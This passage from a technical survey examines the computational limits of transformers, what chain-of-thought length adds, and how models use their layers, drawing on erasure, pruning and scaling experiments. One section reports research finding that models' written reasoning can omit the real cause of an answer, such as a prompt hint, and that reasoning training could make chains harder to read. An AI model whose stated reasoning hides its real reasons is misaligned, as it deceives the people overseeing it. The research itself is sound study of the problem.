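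The position vectors contain the circuit's layout, so this proof uses different weights for each input length. Other proofs, which Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize, have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tokens the transformer writes record the machine's state and the tape's contents.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length $n$. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ as the class of problems that some transformer can decide in a number of steps at most proportional to $r(n)$.

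| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| a constant number | only problems in TC0, as with one pass |
| proportional to $\log n$ | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to $n$ | everything a finite-state automaton can, including the cups, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute |

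Merrill and Sabharwal obtained the results for linear and polynomial chains in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits them with the match between polynomial chains and P. Context-sensitive languages are, roughly, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the input's length.

A logarithmic number of tokens adds nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. With a vocabulary of two symbols and an input of a million tokens, a chain of 20 tokens has about a million possible versions. A circuit can contain a separate subcircuit for each version, and these can check in parallel whether every token is the one the transformer would have written after the tokens before it. The circuit then outputs the answer from the version that passes. With a chain of 1,000 tokens, the number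 of versions has 302 digits, which is too many to check this way. Li and colleagues used this argument for transformers whose numbers have a logarithmic number of bits and no exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for such short chains was slightly looser.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng and colleagues had already found a similar contrast for arithmetic expressions such as 7 × (2 + 3) − 4, calculated modulo a prime. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate all of these expressions directly, even when its width grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Arithmetic can encode logic, since for 0s and 1s "and" is multiplication and "not" is subtraction from 1, and evaluating logical formulas is as hard as anything in NC1. A transformer of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes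 out the steps.

### The ceiling of a task

These theorems are about whether some transformer with a chain can solve a task. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a particular trained transformer can still do when it loses the content of its chain. They compare it with the best accuracy that any shallow circuit could reach on the task, which they call the ceiling:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\left[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,\right]$$

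Here $C$ ranges over circuits with majority gates, depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The input $x$ has length $n$ and is drawn at random from the task, $r$ is a string of random bits, and $y(x)$ is the correct answer. We have to choose $d$ and $s$ before $n$, because for any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer.

Since the ceiling is an average, it can be close to 1 even for a task on which every shallow circuit fails for some inputs. For example, if at most three rearrangements move any cups in nearly every list, a shallow circuit can pick out those few, combine them, and nearly always be right. It may still fail on longer lists with more rearrangements that move cups.

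For five cups and random rearrangements, a circuit's accuracy is at most 1/60. It can determine whether the number of odd rearrangements is odd or even, which narrows the 120 possible results to 60, but then it has to guess. If the list contains only even rearrangements (the group A5), there are 60 possible results from the start and counting doesn't narrow them, so the circuit can do no better than guess, with accuracy again 1/60. He and colleagues call such a task maximally serial.

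This figure relies on the same unproved assumption as the limits on a single pass, that TC0 and NC1 differ. That assumption implies only that every shallow circuit fails on some lists. To extend the result to random lists, He and colleagues disguise a list. They insert a random rearrangement and its reverse between every two neighboring moves, then merge each of these with the move beside it. They also add a random rearrangement at each end. The new list looks completely random, but anyone who knows what was added at the ends can recover the original result. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, it could be run on many disguised copies of any list in parallel, and the correct result could be worked out from the pattern of its answers. Under the assumption, no such circuit exists.

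### Erasing, imitating and reading a chain

Running a network a constant number of times in a row only multiplies its depth by a constant, so the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit and cannot exceed the limit on what such circuits can compute. From this, He and colleagues derive three theorems that hold however the network was trained.

The Necessity theorem covers the case where a model writes its chain and the chain is then replaced with other text, such as the question repeated many times. The passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer, which depends only on the replacement text and the pass that reads it. Together these form a shallow circuit, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. On random lists from A5, the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing, and training cannot raise it.

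The Depth theorem is about imitation. Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write chains like the model's. Let $\eta_n$ be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no chain in common. Then

$$\mathrm{accuracy\ of\ the\ model} - \mathrm{shallow}_n \le \eta_n$$

For a model that is right 90 percent of the time on A5, the distance must be at least 0.88. The steps of its chain must depend on each other over a number of rounds that grows with the input, so no method can compress the chain into a fixed number of tokens. Parts that a short calculation can recover from the rest don't count towards these rounds and can be removed. He and colleagues conjecture that the chain for A5 must grow at least about as fast as $n/\log n$.

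According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model itself produces the answer from them in one more pass. The same reasoning applies to a second model that grades chains in one pass. It can check all the lines in the record of the cups at once, because each line follows from the one before by a single lookup. If a chain contains only a conclusion, a one-pass grader that could check it could also have solved the problem.

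Like the other circuit results, these theorems don't rule out a real network doing dozens of sequential steps while it reads the question or produces the answer.

### Small transformers with and without a chain

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on several tasks of this kind. Some models learned to write the running result after every element, and others learned to answer immediately. The controls were two tasks with a ceiling of 1, addition modulo 60 and a slightly more complicated group of 60 elements, $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$. The table gives approximate accuracies for four-layer networks on lists of 128 elements.

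| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | With a chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | 1/60 | 1 |
| $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/4 |
| Five cups, all rearrangements | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| Five cups, even rearrangements (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

On A5, replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer reached 71 to 80 percent with their chains and also fell to chance without them.

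Erasing a model's chain shows how much that model relies on it, but doesn't by itself show that the task requires one. Models trained with a chain to add modulo 60 fell to chance when they lost it, even though models trained to answer at once can do the same task. To infer what a task requires, we would need to know independently the best accuracy possible without a chain. Training also misses some shallow solutions that exist. On $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, the models that answered at once got the part of the result that depends only on counting, then guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

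He and colleagues also measured how far into a list of elements from A5 a single pass could track the running result. Two layers reached about 8 elements, four layers about 30 and eight layers about 110, whatever the length of the list. These networks received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback does not explain these limits. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives only about 31 elements for eight layers, which suggests that the exact reach depends a good deal on how the networks are trained and measured.

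In another experiment, they trained four-layer networks to write only every second, fourth or eighth running result, and all of them stayed at the guessing rate. These networks probably failed because training did not find the solution. Four layers are enough to combine two elements, since the same kind of network tracked about 30 in one pass. He and colleagues take the failure as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain with half as many steps still grows with the input.

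### What open models lose without their chains

He and colleagues then put the A5 task into words for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt names 60 orientations of an object, lists the rotations to apply and includes a table of their effects. With a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model was right 62 percent of the time for 4 rotations, 29 percent for 8 and 4 percent for 16. Without a chain of thought, its accuracy never exceeded 3 percent.

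Lack of depth is unlikely to explain the failure on such short lists. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 21 layers are enough for 16 rotations, and all of these models have more. However, their construction builds the rules into the weights, while here the rules are in the prompt. The models also fell to chance on the two control groups, whose ceiling is 1, although He and colleagues had expected performance there to hold up without the chain. The models evidently worked through every list step by step, even when a shortcut was available.

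The same researchers erased the chains of thought of four open reasoning models on competition mathematics problems. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500, and two years of AIME, an American high-school competition. The models wrote their reasoning as usual, then saw an altered version of it and had to answer immediately.

Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The remaining accuracy was between 13% and 33%, and was highest for the largest model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 points on the 2025 AIME.

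Nobody knows the ceiling of either benchmark, so these losses do not show how many of the problems require serial computation. He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems a model solves without serial computation. Their own controls show that this may be an underestimate, because a model used to writing out its work can fail at problems a single pass could solve. The losses do show that these models relied heavily on what they had written.

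Cutting chains short had a more gradual effect. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 13, 33 and 60 percent when the first quarter, half and three quarters of the chain were kept. The kept part already contained the correct answer for 16, 38 and 68 percent of the problems, so the model seems to have succeeded mostly when it could copy the answer from there.

This also explains why shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model or benchmark. The order mattered while the model was writing, since later sentences used earlier results. Once a sentence states the answer, a single pass can find it anywhere in the chain.

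Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33 percent on MATH-500, even though the correct answer still appeared somewhere in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues argue that recovering it would mean putting the tokens back in order, which is serial work. A simpler explanation may be that an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, and nothing in scrambled text marks which of many numbers is the answer. The models had also rarely seen such text. A drop in accuracy after shuffling is evidence about how the model reads the chain, but it tells us little about what the chain contains. The paper's own mathematics includes two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly, yet after shuffling one remains accurate and the other falls almost to chance.

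The pattern was similar in 19 versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained further with reinforcement learning, whether they rewarded correct answers or gave rewards at random.

### One long chain or many short ones

Many passes can also be run side by side, by sampling many short replies and taking a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where this works very badly. The prompt lists the connections in two separate networks of points, and the model has to say which of two destinations can be reached from a given starting point.

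Counting votes takes only majority gates, so a shallow circuit can still compute a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length. If TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in logarithmic memory, such a vote is hardly more accurate than a coin toss, but a single chain of polynomial length can solve every case by exploring the network step by step.

To compare longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. Their hardest networks have a row of $d$ junctions, each joined to the next by a short route and a long one. A short chain succeeds only if nearly every guess at a junction is right, while a longer one has enough steps for detours. The researchers proved that when chains are somewhat longer than the shortest route but too short for typical detours, the number of votes needed for reasonable accuracy grows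 exponentially with $d$. The proof covers only the simplified model, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that transformers are restricted in the same way.

They also trained transformers with four layers on such networks, with dead ends added at the junctions. Some learned from examples that contained only the shortest route. These models could not see which way led onward, and they found the shortest route about as often as a random walker who never turns back:

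$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{\,d-1}}$$

The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 768 with five junctions and about 1 in 786,000 with ten. Sampling many short chains raised the success rate only as fast as repeated guessing would. Models trained on the same amount of text, but with examples that included wrong turns and backtracking, solved the five-junction task every time.

Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a smaller version of the task. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning before voting helped at all, partly because they began by describing their plan. After that point, extra samples became more useful and extra length became less useful. The exponential gap therefore applies to tasks in which each step depends on the last. When one lucky idea is enough to solve a problem, many short attempts may be a better use of the same number of passes.

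### Whether the chain gives the real reasons

Critics of this view point out that a model's chain of thought may not be the reasoning behind its answer. As evidence, He and colleagues cite studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which found that models' chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer. If the prompt hints that the answer is B, for example, a model might choose B because of the hint and then write a page of argument that never mentions it.

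This is a serious objection to taking a chain's words at face value, but not to the claim that the chain adds computation. The theorems require only that the answer depend on the chain's content, whatever its words appear to mean. A model could track the cups by writing "17" for one arrangement and "blue" for another. A person reading the chain would learn nothing from it, but the next pass would still have the state it needed.

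A misleading chain is most likely where one pass can already produce the answer, because the model then doesn't need the text to reach it. For a long enough list of swaps, the text has to contain the running state in some form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect that form to be readable in most cases: models first learn to write by imitating people. They add that training for reasoning rewards whatever text leads to correct answers, and that scaling up this training a great deal could make chains harder to read.

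### Whether training teaches a model to use its chain

As with single passes, a transformer may not learn everything it could do with a chain of thought, and Merrill and Sabharwal state that they studied only what transformers can express. The evidence on learning is mixed. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that Feng and colleagues' models, trained on expressions with up to 15 numbers, could handle longer ones, but only up to 18 numbers. A procedure that worked one step at a time should have handled much longer expressions.

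When a chain does help a model learn, the written steps may help by providing correct intermediate answers to learn from, as well as by adding depth. In He and colleagues' experiments, models that received only the final answer learned nothing on any of the four groups, even for adding eight numbers modulo 60, which needs hardly any depth. Parity, which transformers are known for failing to learn, also became learnable in a single pass once the networks were given the running answer at every position. Of 18 such networks, 15 got at least 99.7 percent right.

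To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained some networks to predict the running results but did not let them read these back. With this training, networks with few layers did well on sums modulo 7 for lists of moderate length. When the task was to track the arrangement of the five cups, most of these networks did no better than picking a cup at random, and only networks that wrote and reread the running arrangement did well. The contrast was similar for repeated squaring modulo a prime, in which each result is the input to the next multiplication. There, a single layer was enough for networks that wrote and reread the intermediate results.

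In all these experiments, researchers supplied the steps. habryka objected that ordinary training on text does not supply them. During pretraining, the network predicts every position in parallel from the true preceding text, so it never learns whether a token it wrote itself would have made later tokens easier to predict. For example, he said, a model might solve a long problem more reliably if it restated the question from time to time, but if people don't do this in their writing, a model trained to imitate them won't either. dxu expected that steps learned on short stretches would mostly combine into longer ones, and cited AlphaZero as a precedent. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from searches of 800 positions and plays even better when it searches more.

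They agreed that a little reinforcement learning on whole replies might fix the problem, and Mirtaheri and colleagues found something close to this with a small model. After training on fairly direct routes through a network with three junctions, the model gave a valid route 21 percent of the time. They had it attempt 500,000 problems, trained it on the chains that reached a destination, and repeated the process. After four rounds, it succeeded 92 percent of the time. Its chains had become longer, and it had learned to back out of dead ends, which none of its original examples showed. But the method depends on some attempts succeeding by luck. The model trained only on shortest routes found no valid routes when there were five junctions, so this method would have had almost no successful chains to train it on.

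## Whether more layers make a model more capable

A chain of thought gives a model more sequential steps but requires many passes. Designers can also lengthen a single pass by adding layers. If depth limits what a pass can do, a deep model should manage tasks that a shallower one of the same size cannot, and a trained model should need more of its layers for problems with more steps. Experiments support the first prediction for reasoning tasks but only weakly for ordinary text. The evidence for the second is mixed.

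### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

Adding layers also adds parameters, and larger models predict text better whatever their shape. A fair comparison therefore keeps the total fixed by making the deeper model narrower. Apart from the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, a standard transformer with $\ell$ layers and vectors of $m$ entries has about

$$N \approx 12\,\ell\,m^2$$

parameters, so a model with four times as many layers must have vectors half as wide.

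In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared many such shapes. A model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 entries came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and 1,600 entries, after a correction for a small difference in size. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions departed clearly from the common trend. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that loss depends strongly on the number of parameters and only weakly on the model's shape. A 3 percent difference still matters, because in their formula loss is proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so lowering loss by 3 percent takes about 50 percent more parameters.

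Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, thought this conclusion hid a change in behaviour. They analyzed a simplified transformer without softmax, ReLU or normalization. Each layer multiplies together a query, a key and a value, which are three copies of its input, so the number of input vectors an output can combine roughly triples with every layer. That number is 364 after six layers and 265,720 after twelve.

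Levine and colleagues measured how well a network can combine information from different input tokens. They split the tokens into two sets, A and B, and wrote the network's output as a sum of terms, each the product of something computed from A alone and something computed from B alone. The smallest number of terms needed is the separation rank. A rank of one means that the two sets contribute separately, and a high rank means that the output depends on detailed combinations of the two. They proved that this rank grows doubly exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, until depth reaches a threshold that grows as the logarithm of the width. The threshold exists because narrow vectors cannot hold so many combinations. Past it, depth and width help about equally.

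A wider network should therefore benefit from more layers before it reaches the threshold. Levine and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers and found the expected change. They also found that some networks were too deep for their size and did worse than shallower, wider ones. They extrapolated from these experiments to estimate the best depth and width for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and for a model with a trillion parameters.

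| Parameters | Layers as trained | Width as trained | Best number of layers | Best width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 23 | 555 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 42 | 1,550 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 60 | 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 80 | 13,500 |
| 1 trillion | – | – | 95 | 30,100 |

By this estimate, most of the GPT-3 models had too few layers, and the largest had too many. The best depth for the largest GPT-3 model is only about 3.5 times that for the smallest, though the largest has 1,400 times as many parameters. These are projections well beyond the sizes that Levine and colleagues trained. Like Kaplan and colleagues, Levine and colleagues judged a model by how well it predicts text.

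### When loss hides the value of depth

Depth matters more in tests of particular skills. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model may see "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence during training and then have to interpret a sentence in which somebody finds a hedgehog. They pretrained models on text and fine-tuned them on four tasks. Three tasks were to translate sentences into a formal notation, and the fourth was to turn active sentences into passive ones. Deeper models generally did better on the new combinations.

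Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a clearer effect for school arithmetic. They trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers, at two sizes, on word problems they generated. The four-layer models did poorly even with vectors of 1,920 entries. These problems require some planning before the first line of the solution. For example, to find the weight of a basket, a model may have to work back to the apples in it and the weight of each apple, and ignore the pears. Ye and colleagues think this hidden planning requires depth, and they note that a model needs less depth if the solutions it trains on write the planning out. By contrast, they cite earlier work on storing and retrieving facts in which only the size of the model mattered, even with two layers.

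These findings are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, because rare tokens barely affect average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 results from a calculation with several dependent steps. A shallow model gives the correct token a probability of 10 percent, and a deep model gives it 90 percent. The deep model's loss on that token is lower by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Averaged over the whole text, the difference is 0.00022, roughly a hundredth of a percent of a typical loss of 2. Yet on a test made up only of such calculations, the deep model would be right far more often. Ye and colleagues make the same point, noting that mathematical reasoning is a tiny fraction of pretraining data. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which depth had an unusually strong effect on accuracy after fine-tuning, although model shape generally had little effect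 on pretraining loss.

In both studies, researchers trained the models on the same kind of task they later used to test them. Depth evidently helps a network trained this way. A large language model learns mostly from general text, so its extra layers might do something else.

### Removing layers from a trained model

One way to test whether more layers make a model more capable is to remove some. A network can still work without them because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If a layer adds little, the next layer receives nearly the same vector without it.

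Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, chose which layers to remove by comparing the vector $x$ that enters a block of consecutive layers with the vector $y$ that leaves it:

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

This distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1/2 if they are at right angles. For each block length, the researchers removed the block with the smallest average distance, which was usually in the deeper part of the network. They then trained the shortened model briefly on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut.

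Meta's 80-layer Llama-2-70B kept nearly all its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions until it had lost 40 to 50 percent of its layers. Its score then fell abruptly to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Other models' scores dropped sooner, after Mistral 7B had lost 35 percent of its layers, Phi-2 25 percent and the Qwen models 20 percent. A simpler method, which removed the deepest layers except the final one, worked almost as well after the repair.

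The models' loss on ordinary text, however, rose steadily as layers were removed, even after the repair and while MMLU scores stayed flat. Removing any number of layers also made Llama-2-70B worse on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers hold most of the knowledge needed for exam questions and that the deeper ones matter for reasoning.

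The shortened model's failures at arithmetic might also come from the length of its answers. It writes out its solution to a GSM8K problem, so a small loss of accuracy at each token could add up to a wrong answer. Gromov and colleagues checked this by letting the model write out its reasoning on MMLU too. Accuracy again stayed flat as they removed layers, so long outputs alone do not make a shortened model fail. But the model can still choose the right one of four options after a slip that would ruin a calculation, so the check does not fully rule out accumulated errors. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing layers also harms test-time scaling, the improvement models get from using more computation to answer.

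### How layers affect one another

Removing a layer shows whether a model can do without it, but not whether other layers were building on its results, as serial computation requires. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, another 80-layer model.

They first examined what each layer adds to the residual stream. In the first half of the network, the additions are large compared with the vector already there. They shrink sharply around the middle and grow again only in the last few layers. Their direction also changes around the middle. For most of the first half, the additions point partly against the existing vector, which suggests that layers erase information and replace it. In the second half, they point partly along the existing vector and so strengthen it.

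Another experiment ran a prompt through the model twice, leaving out one layer the second time, and compared what every later layer added in the two runs. Leaving out an early layer greatly changed what the later layers added. Leaving out a layer in the second half changed this much less, although it affected the prediction of the next token about as much. Late layers therefore matter for the output, but they seem to work largely independently of one another.

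The researchers then left out a layer only at the earlier positions in a text and measured the effect only at the later ones. The effect dropped sharply at layer 40, and leaving out a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect. Some decline is unavoidable, because later positions can use a result from layer 70 only in the last ten layers, but that does not explain a sharp drop when half the network remains.

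A method called the logit lens helps explain what the late layers do. It multiplies the vector from an intermediate layer by the output matrix, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions start to approach the final one about halfway through the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

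They also asked whether harder problems draw on deeper layers. If $e_k$ measures the influence of layer $k$ on later layers at future tokens, the average depth of that influence is

$$d = \sum_{k} k\,\frac{e_k}{\sum_{j} e_j}$$

If only layers 10 and 30 had any influence, and both had the same amount, this depth score would be 20. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a model had to chain together to answer a question. In a sum with several steps, the model also did not use the numbers needed for later steps any deeper into the network than those needed for earlier steps.

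Their last test compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's vector from the small model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both. The larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the small model should have nothing that corresponds to them.

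A linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small component that matters for a rare calculation, so this test is better evidence about typical text than about the hardest problems. Csordás and colleagues also found that among 132 open base models, the deeper ones generally scored higher, even after allowing for other measures of scale. Extra layers therefore improve a model's results, even if by small refinements.

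### Harder problems and longer reasoning

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated each model's effective depth, the number of layers that contribute new computation, by finding where the layers' additions switch from opposing the existing vector to strengthening it. They compared effective depth on easy text from HellaSwag and on problems from AIME, the high-school math competition. They also compared the original models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long chains of thought from its R1 model. The table gives the effective depth as a share of all layers.

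| Parameters | Layers | Original, HellaSwag | Original, AIME | Long-reasoning version, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 73% | 73% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share remains stable as models grow and that neither harder tasks nor training on long reasoning raises it. The versions trained on long reasoning are much better at mathematics, so their advantage probably comes from what they compute over many forward passes.

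Since the share of effective layers stays stable, their number grows with the model's depth. By this measure, the smallest model has about 16 effective layers on AIME and the largest has 46, so adding layers did lengthen the useful part of the computation. But the measured share depends heavily on the method. When Hu and colleagues instead looked for the layer where the logit lens comes halfway to the final prediction, the shares for the original models on AIME were 86 to 94 percent. The same method put one small model's effective depth at 7 percent on GSM8K and 89 percent on AIME, which is very unlikely to reflect a real difference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

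Using AIME to test whether harder problems take more layers has another drawback. Harder problems have longer solutions, but each token in them may need no more computation than a token in an easy solution. An average over all the tokens would then show no difference, even in a model that used extra layers for tokens that required them.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring a one-token answer. The model reads a story that lists family relations and must name the relation between two people. In the simplest stories, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. In longer stories, the model must combine up to ten relations, still within one pass.

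In smaller pretrained models, the logit lens showed answers to short and long stories emerging at about the same layer. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer emerged several layers earlier for a short story than for a long one. The researchers also traced how information moved between positions. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", and then replaced the vector at a single position and layer with the one from the original story. If this restored the original answer, that vector carried information that determined the answer. In longer stories, models generally began moving information between positions at an earlier layer, and so used more layers for it.

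The expected difference may be only a few layers, because relations in a story can be combined in pairs, like the swaps of the cups. A story with eight relations therefore needs only two more rounds than a story with two. If each round took only a layer or two, the test would miss much of the difference. This explanation does not apply to the chains of facts that Csordás and colleagues used, because those facts are in the weights and each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

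Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, two older open families, on 1,000 stories. Some runs adjusted all the weights, and others made only restricted changes to the attention matrices. Both methods produced models that used more layers to combine information from longer stories, but the effect was stronger when all the weights could change. With those models, answers to longer stories also emerged in later layers.

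However, the models whose weights had all changed could no longer write ordinary text, and they did worse on stories longer than those in training. The others kept their general ability and handled the longer stories without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that processing ordinary language takes up some of the layers, such as those that assemble words from tokens, leaving fewer for long calculations. The training data may also have left the fully adjusted models with no spare layers for longer stories.

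Differences between easy and hard predictions also appear in ordinary text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", and later layers changed about 80 percent of these guesses. Predictions of punctuation and function words settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. On multiple-choice questions, the model moved the permitted answers to the top of its ranking in roughly the first half of the network and chose among them in the second half.

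The last result suggests that the second half of the layers sometimes does more than refine a prediction the model has already made. It is weaker evidence that models use depth to compute long chains of results, each building on the last. The prediction of a noun can settle at a later layer than that of a comma simply because there are more plausible nouns, and several layers may contribute to the choice without any layer depending on the one before.

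### Why the loss falls as one over depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways a network might use its layers. Under compositional assembly, each layer builds higher-level results from the previous layer's results, and extra layers make new kinds of result possible. Under procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along one smooth path from input to output, and extra layers make the steps finer. Under ensemble averaging, many layers make much the same change, each with its own errors, and the errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds up the changes.

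To tell these apart, they measured how far each layer turns the vector at a position. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turn it by nearly a right angle. The layers in between turn it by similar, much smaller angles for 99.6 percent of tokens, and the exceptions are mostly at the start of a document. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turns the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. That counts against compositional assembly, in which early layers should do the same work in every model and added layers should do something new. Neighbouring layers also change the vector in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path their changes would be similar.

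Liu and colleagues then split the usual scaling law into separate terms for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = \frac{c_m}{m^{0.98}} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell^{1.2}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{0.30}} + L_0$$

Researchers fitted a formula for a model's loss to about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, with an average error of 0.4 percent. The fitted exponent for depth is consistent with 1, given its uncertainty of 0.3 in either direction. If it is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Going from 10 layers to 20 would then lower the loss eight times as much as going from 80 to 160, even though the second step adds eight times as many layers.

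An exponent of 1 is what averaging predicts. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers supplies $1/\ell$ of the required change, with an independent error of size $\varepsilon/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\ell} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

Close to the best possible prediction, the loss rises with the square of the error, which gives a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^2/\ell$. On a smooth path, each step's error shrinks much faster, as $1/\ell^2$. The same reasoning gives a total error proportional to $1/\ell^{3/2}$ and a loss proportional to $1/\ell^3$, well outside the fitted range.

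Small networks behaved as this calculation predicts. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a random network with 128 layers. When every layer of the larger network had the same weights, so that its vectors followed a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training. When its layers had unrelated weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the imitating networks changed their vectors much as language models do. However, the exponent was also near 1 on smooth paths when training was incomplete. Liu and colleagues therefore rely on the combination of evidence and accept that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

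Their account still allows composition on a larger scale. Layers may form groups with different functions, such as one that retrieves facts about a landmark and another that picks out the city. Adding layers would then make each group larger and more accurate without creating new groups. Kaplan and colleagues had noted in 2020 that shape would matter little if a deep transformer behaved like a collection of shallower ones.

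The two theories of depth lead to different advice for designers. Since both exponents in Liu and colleagues' law are close to 1, depth and width should grow in proportion, so a model with 1,400 times as many parameters should have about 11 times as many layers. Levine and colleagues projected 3.5 times as many. OpenAI increased the depth of its GPT-3 models eightfold over that range. Both recommendations are meant to minimise average loss, so neither gives the best shape for a model that has to solve serial problems in one pass.

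### What would show that depth is the limit

The theorems about fixed depth are upper bounds. These experiments do not contradict them, but they suggest that a trained model can fail well before it reaches the bound. If only the first 40 of a model's 80 layers did work that other layers could build on, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula the model could track the cups through 256 swaps instead of 262,144. With different weights, though, the model could use the other 40 layers too.

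Depth could still be the limit even if layers mostly average. The scaling law describes the loss over all text, to which serial problems contribute very little. A network could therefore rely on averaging for nearly every token and still have too few layers for a few. The studies of arithmetic and compositional generalization suggest that depth makes a difference to serial tasks once training includes them, as do Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with networks trained on rearrangements of five objects.

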